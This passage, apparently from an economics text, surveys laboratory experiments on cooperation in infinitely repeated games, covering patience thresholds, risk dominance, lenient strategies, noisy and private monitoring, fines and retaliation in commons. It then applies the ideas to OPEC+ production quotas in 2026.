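Across the pooled experiments, players cooperated more when δ was above the patience threshold. At the start of their first repeated game, 51% cooperated if δ was high enough for grim trigger to work, compared with 34% if it was not. By the seventh game, the figures were 49% and 14%. Experience therefore widened the gap by reducing cooperation where it was not an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette had already found the same decline in their own experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

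But an average of 49% means that about half the players defected when cooperation was an equilibrium. Behaviour also varied widely between such games. In two of them δ was 0.875, far above the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.33, yet 86% of players cooperated at the start of the seventh game in one and only about a third did in the other.

The two games differ mainly in what a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects. If mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, this loss is 0.33 in the first game and 3.5 in the second. The patience threshold does not depend on this loss because it is calculated for a player whose partner is following grim trigger, which a real player can't be sure of.

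Suppose a player in the helping game thinks that the partner is equally likely to be following grim trigger or always refusing. If the player follows grim trigger too, it gets 2/(1 − δ) from the first kind of partner and −1 from the second. If it always refuses, it gets 3 from the first and nothing from the second. Helping is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) − 1 ≥ 3

so δ must be at least 1/2 instead of 1/3. When cooperation passes this test, game theorists call it *risk-dominant*. With the letters used earlier for the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the general condition is

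δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

In the resource game with a choice of 30 or 40 units, this gives 0.6, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger.

Players cooperated more when cooperation was also risk-dominant, with 56% cooperating at the start of the seventh game and 63% at the start of the 15th. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, they cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. Risk dominance was not always enough, since cooperation was risk-dominant in both games with a δ of 0.875.

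Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also calculate how likely the partner must be to follow grim trigger before cooperating is worthwhile. This minimum probability is 5% and 35% in the two games with a δ of 0.875. In the helping game, it falls from 50% at δ = 0.5 to 17% at δ = 0.75 and 6% at δ = 0.9. Across the experiments, cooperation was high only when this minimum was low. Economists who assume that firms collude whenever an equilibrium allows it are therefore likely to predict too much collusion.

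Smaller cuts should require less trust. In the resource game at δ = 0.6, suppose a user is choosing between grim trigger and taking 40 units in every round. If the agreement is to take 30 each, grim trigger is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 50% likely to follow it too. If the agreement is to take 35 each, a 12.5% chance is enough, because a user who cuts by 5 units against an uncooperative partner loses 25 instead of 100. The pooled experiments can't test this, since they all gave players two choices.

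Past games also influence cooperation. A player whose last partner had cooperated at the start of their game was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, who was usually a different person. A player whose last game happened to run for 15 rounds was 6 points more likely to cooperate than one whose last game ended after five, although the chance of continuing was the same. Two groups with identical payoffs and patience could therefore settle into different habits because of a few early games.

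### The strategies people choose

Researchers find out which strategies people follow by asking players for a complete plan or by estimating from their moves how many follow each strategy on a list. The two methods give similar results when players see every move. Three strategies (always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat) account for most players in 15 of the 17 treatments that the survey compares.

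The next table comes from an experiment in which Dal Bó and Fréchette asked players for their plans. The temptation to defect was strong, so grim trigger needed a δ of at least 0.72 to sustain cooperation, and cooperation was risk-dominant only at 0.82 or above.

| δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 17% | 39% |
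| 0.95 | 22% | 6% | 25% |

The remaining players chose other plans. Passing the first threshold had little effect, but passing the second had a large one. The slight reversal at 0.95 may not mean much, because only 36 people played that version.

Tit-for-tat is popular even though its threat is not credible, perhaps because two players who make no mistakes never have to carry it out. Pavlov's threat is credible when players are patient enough, but the strategy was never common. Under Pavlov, both players cooperate right after both have defected, and Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber suspected in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that most people would find this counterintuitive.

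People seem to cooperate in these games mainly for what they will get later. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, players could choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated more when the game might continue. Few cooperated in a last round, even after learning that the other player was doing so. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, patience, intelligence or gender systematically affects cooperation when cooperation is an equilibrium.

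### Slow to punish after mistakes

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how people respond when some defections are accidents. In their version of the helping game, 384 subjects could pay 2 to give a partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In most sessions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's refusal was deliberate.

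At this error rate, a pair has a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without a mistake. Grim trigger would usually end cooperation early, and tit-for-tat would often lead to a long series of retaliatory refusals.

When helping gave the partner a benefit of 3, no equilibrium allowed cooperation, and players helped in 32% of rounds. When the benefit was 4, 5 or 8, they helped in 49% to 61% of rounds. In those three treatments, 63% to 67% of players who saw a partner refuse for the first time kept helping in the next round. Fudenberg and colleagues call this *leniency* and distinguish it from *forgiveness*, which means returning to cooperation after having punished.

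In further sessions, they kept the benefit at 8 and changed the error rate:

| Chance that a move is reversed | Rounds with help | Lenient after a first refusal | Forgiving after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Small errors made players much more lenient and did not reduce cooperation. Larger errors did reduce cooperation, and players were somewhat less lenient than with small errors, which Fudenberg and colleagues found surprising. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's database of repeated studies lists only one replication, which was successful.

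With an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit of 8, an estimated 63% of players used lenient strategies and only 7% used plain tit-for-tat. The most common lenient strategy was to refuse once after the partner had refused twice in a row. A selfish partner could exploit this strategy by refusing every other round, and it was not an equilibrium in any treatment. But few people seem to have exploited it, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in every treatment where cooperation was an equilibrium. A strategy that is not an equilibrium can therefore still earn well against the people a player is likely to meet.

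Fudenberg and colleagues included 20 strategies in their estimates, but not contrite tit-for-tat. Their players had the information to follow it, since they knew about their own mistakes and saw every move that took effect. Any players who held back to make up for a mistake would have been counted under another strategy. The high leniency rates do not depend on which strategies were included, because they come directly from players' moves.

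### Shared and private signals

In theory, private signals are a serious obstacle. If Ann's gauge raises an alarm that Ben can't see, she has little reason to act on it. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) tested whether such signals are also an obstacle in practice. Its 206 subjects played a prisoner's dilemma that continued with a probability of 0.9. One group saw each other's moves exactly. In the other two groups, each report of a move was wrong 10% of the time. In one of these groups, both players saw both reports, while in the other, each player saw only the report about the partner. Each pair of moves gave the same average payoffs in all three groups.

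| What players saw | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact moves | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy reports, visible to both | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy reports, each visible to one player | 61% | 46% |

These figures come from the last four games of each session. Players with private reports cooperated about as much as those who saw everything. In both noisy treatments, the most common cooperative strategies were all lenient, but players with private reports were slower to resume cooperating once they had begun to punish.

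Aoyagi and colleagues found that players reacted more strongly to exact moves than to noisy reports, the opposite of what one standard theory predicts. In the simplest equilibrium for private signals, a relative of generous tit-for-tat, players react to the last report just strongly enough to keep the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. With the payoffs in this experiment, a good report should raise the chance of cooperation by 37 percentage points compared with a bad one, while 29 points is enough if players see exact moves. Players apparently reacted less to the noisy reports because they trusted them less.

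The experiment made learning easier than it would be for most users of a resource. After each repeated game, the players saw the complete record of moves and reports, so they could check how often an alarm had been false. The reports were also fairly accurate. In an earlier experiment by Matsushima and Toyama, which Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss, 78% of players cooperated in the first round when private signals were right 90% of the time, but 44% did when the signals were right only 60% of the time. Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect about as much cooperation as this lower figure in a single-round game.

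It may also matter whether a signal identifies one person's behaviour. In an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, both players saw a single noisy number that depended on their joint behaviour, much like a reading of total use. People cooperated less and earned less when the number was noisier. In the experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues and by Aoyagi and colleagues that compared separate reports about each player with and without noise, adding noise did not reduce earnings. This fits the theory, in which a group can punish with less loss to itself if it knows whom to punish, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

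An experiment by Embrey and colleagues tested whether players avoid punishments that they would all want to cancel. Two partners chose how much effort to put into a project and saw only whether it succeeded. They could also make non-binding plans together. David Pearce's version of renegotiation-proofness predicts that adding a medium level of effort will lead pairs to settle for it, because they can no longer credibly threaten a punishment severe enough to sustain high effort. Players rarely chose medium effort. But when the same theory predicted short punishments, forgiving strategies did become more common among those who cooperated. The results therefore partly support the objection that players will talk their way out of a punishment, but the effect was weaker than the theory predicts.

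These experiments offer little evidence on retaliation in proportion to the overuse. With only two moves, players can vary when they start punishing and for how long, but not how severely they punish. The closest result is from the experiment with the noisy number, where players required a worse reading before they started to punish as the noise increased.

### Talk, fines and revenge on a shared resource

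When more than two people share a resource, fines and discussion become more important. The National Research Council's chapter on the commons, by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, analyses experiments by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner. Each user had an endowment of 10 and earned, in addition,

own use × (72 − total use)/4

This game is the running example with 120 replaced by 72 and payoffs divided by four. In a group of eight, the baseline is 8 units each and the joint optimum is 4.5 units each. Discussion and fines each reduced overuse.

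Falk and colleagues focus their analysis on the last round, where self-interest explains neither effect. Imposing a fine costs money that the punisher will never recover, and talking changes nobody's payoff. Falk and colleagues explain both effects with a model in which some people dislike unequal outcomes. Between two people, such a person subtracts from their own payoff α for each unit by which the other is ahead, or β for each unit by which they are ahead themselves, where β is no larger than α.

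In the earlier example, a user can give up 50 to take 250 from a partner who has just overused the resource. The fine narrows the partner's lead by 200, so the user will impose it if 200α is at least 50, that is, if α is at least 0.25. A fairly mild dislike of falling behind is therefore enough to make the fine credible even when no rounds follow.

The model also shows how discussion can help. Suppose both users take 30 units. Slight overuse by one raises that user's payoff by 30 per unit and lowers the partner's by 30, which opens a gap of 60. A user with a β of at least 0.5 does not gain from this. Taking 30 each is then an equilibrium of a single round, as is taking 40 each, and users who talk can agree to take 30, which is better for both. Because the single round has these two equilibria, restraint can also survive in a repeated game with a known end.

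Fines are less effective when offenders can retaliate. Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* credits experiments by Nikiforakis and by Denant-Boemont and colleagues with showing that the gains from punishment depend heavily on whether the rules prevent retaliation. Most earlier experiments allowed only one stage of punishment, so nobody could retaliate against a fine in the same round.

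Wolff's model explains why revenge can be profitable. Three people repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Two of them contribute and fine anyone who does not, but if the offender fines them back, they stop fining and keep contributing. Suppose contributing costs 1 a round, and a fine costs the punisher 1 and the offender 3. An offender who refuses to contribute pays 6 in fines and then 2 to fine both punishers in return. The offender loses this 8 only once but saves 1 in every round, including the first. Revenge is therefore profitable if the game is expected to last more than eight rounds, which means the probability of continuing after each round must be above 7/8.

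In this model, a longer future makes cooperation harder to protect, the opposite of its effect under grim trigger. An offender who fights back until the other two give up on fines can then exploit them for as long as the group lasts. This works only if the other two keep contributing, since otherwise the offender would have nothing left to exploit. A group whose members can take revenge may therefore still need the threat of withdrawing cooperation. Wolff also finds that punishers can help a group escape from general defection, but can't maintain full cooperation when new strategies occasionally appear.

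Withdrawing cooperation seems to be a far weaker deterrent when people can't tell who offended and must retaliate against a whole group than when they can retaliate against a known partner. Duffy and Ochs put people in groups of six or 14, with a new anonymous partner in every round and a 0.9 chance of another round. In theory, cooperation could survive in groups of either size, because one refusal to cooperate would lead to others and eventually harm the first offender. But cooperation soon fell to the level that Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect in single-round games. Pairs who stayed together and played for the same payoffs cooperated much more.

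### OPEC+ and its oil quotas

Oil producers who jointly limit their output face the same problem as users of a shared resource. OPEC+, which includes members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries and other producers such as Russia and Kazakhstan, sets production targets for its members. They can see each other's targets and estimate each other's output, but no court will enforce the targets.

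In April 2023, eight members announced voluntary cuts totalling 1.65 million barrels a day. They gradually reversed these cuts and agreed on the final step on 2 August 2026, according to *Kazakhstan OPEC+ Oil Production Target Rises After Output Agreement* (Haidar, 2026). Combined targets rose by 188,000 barrels a day from September. The Times Of Central Asia's *OPEC* page puts the increase at 62,000 barrels each for Saudi Arabia and Russia and 10,000 for Kazakhstan, whose target became 1.628 million. Only seven members remained in the arrangement by then, because the United Arab Emirates had left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May.

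The targets alone do not show whether the August increase in output was retaliation against members who had exceeded them. All seven members agreed to the increase together, and it raised the targets of several at once, so it did not single anyone out. A group that expected the market to absorb more oil could have made the same decision. To identify retaliation, one would need to show that increases followed overproduction and that the group held back again once the offenders complied.

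OPEC+ also expects members that overproduce to compensate by producing less later. If they cut only one barrel for each extra barrel they produced, the excess amounts to an interest-free loan, as in the mackerel deal. The rule does not bind a country that leaves.

The next dispute is over how to divide the total. OPEC+ has commissioned an independent review of how much each member can produce, to help set its targets for 2027. *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability* (Kemelova, 2026) describes disagreements over some members' capacity. Kazakhstan's energy ministry has denied anonymously sourced reports that it was unhappy with its own assessment. An outside review could give members a common view of their shares and so prevent misunderstandings that set off grim trigger by accident. But if higher capacity brings a higher target, members gain by building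 capacity that the group then has to restrain.

OPEC+ members agreed to leave production levels unchanged in December (Kemelova, 2026, *OPEC+ Countries Agree to Keep Oil Production Levels Unchanged in December*). When the seven met on 29 November, they reaffirmed their commitment to market stability but, unlike on earlier occasions, did not specify quotas for the next year.

They also warned about attacks on energy facilities and said that shipping and insurance cost more than a third of the cargo's value. Such disruption makes it harder to enforce restraint through the market. When damaged facilities and blocked routes move the price, it becomes a less reliable sign of cheating. And countries that can't get more oil to their customers can't credibly threaten to flood the market.
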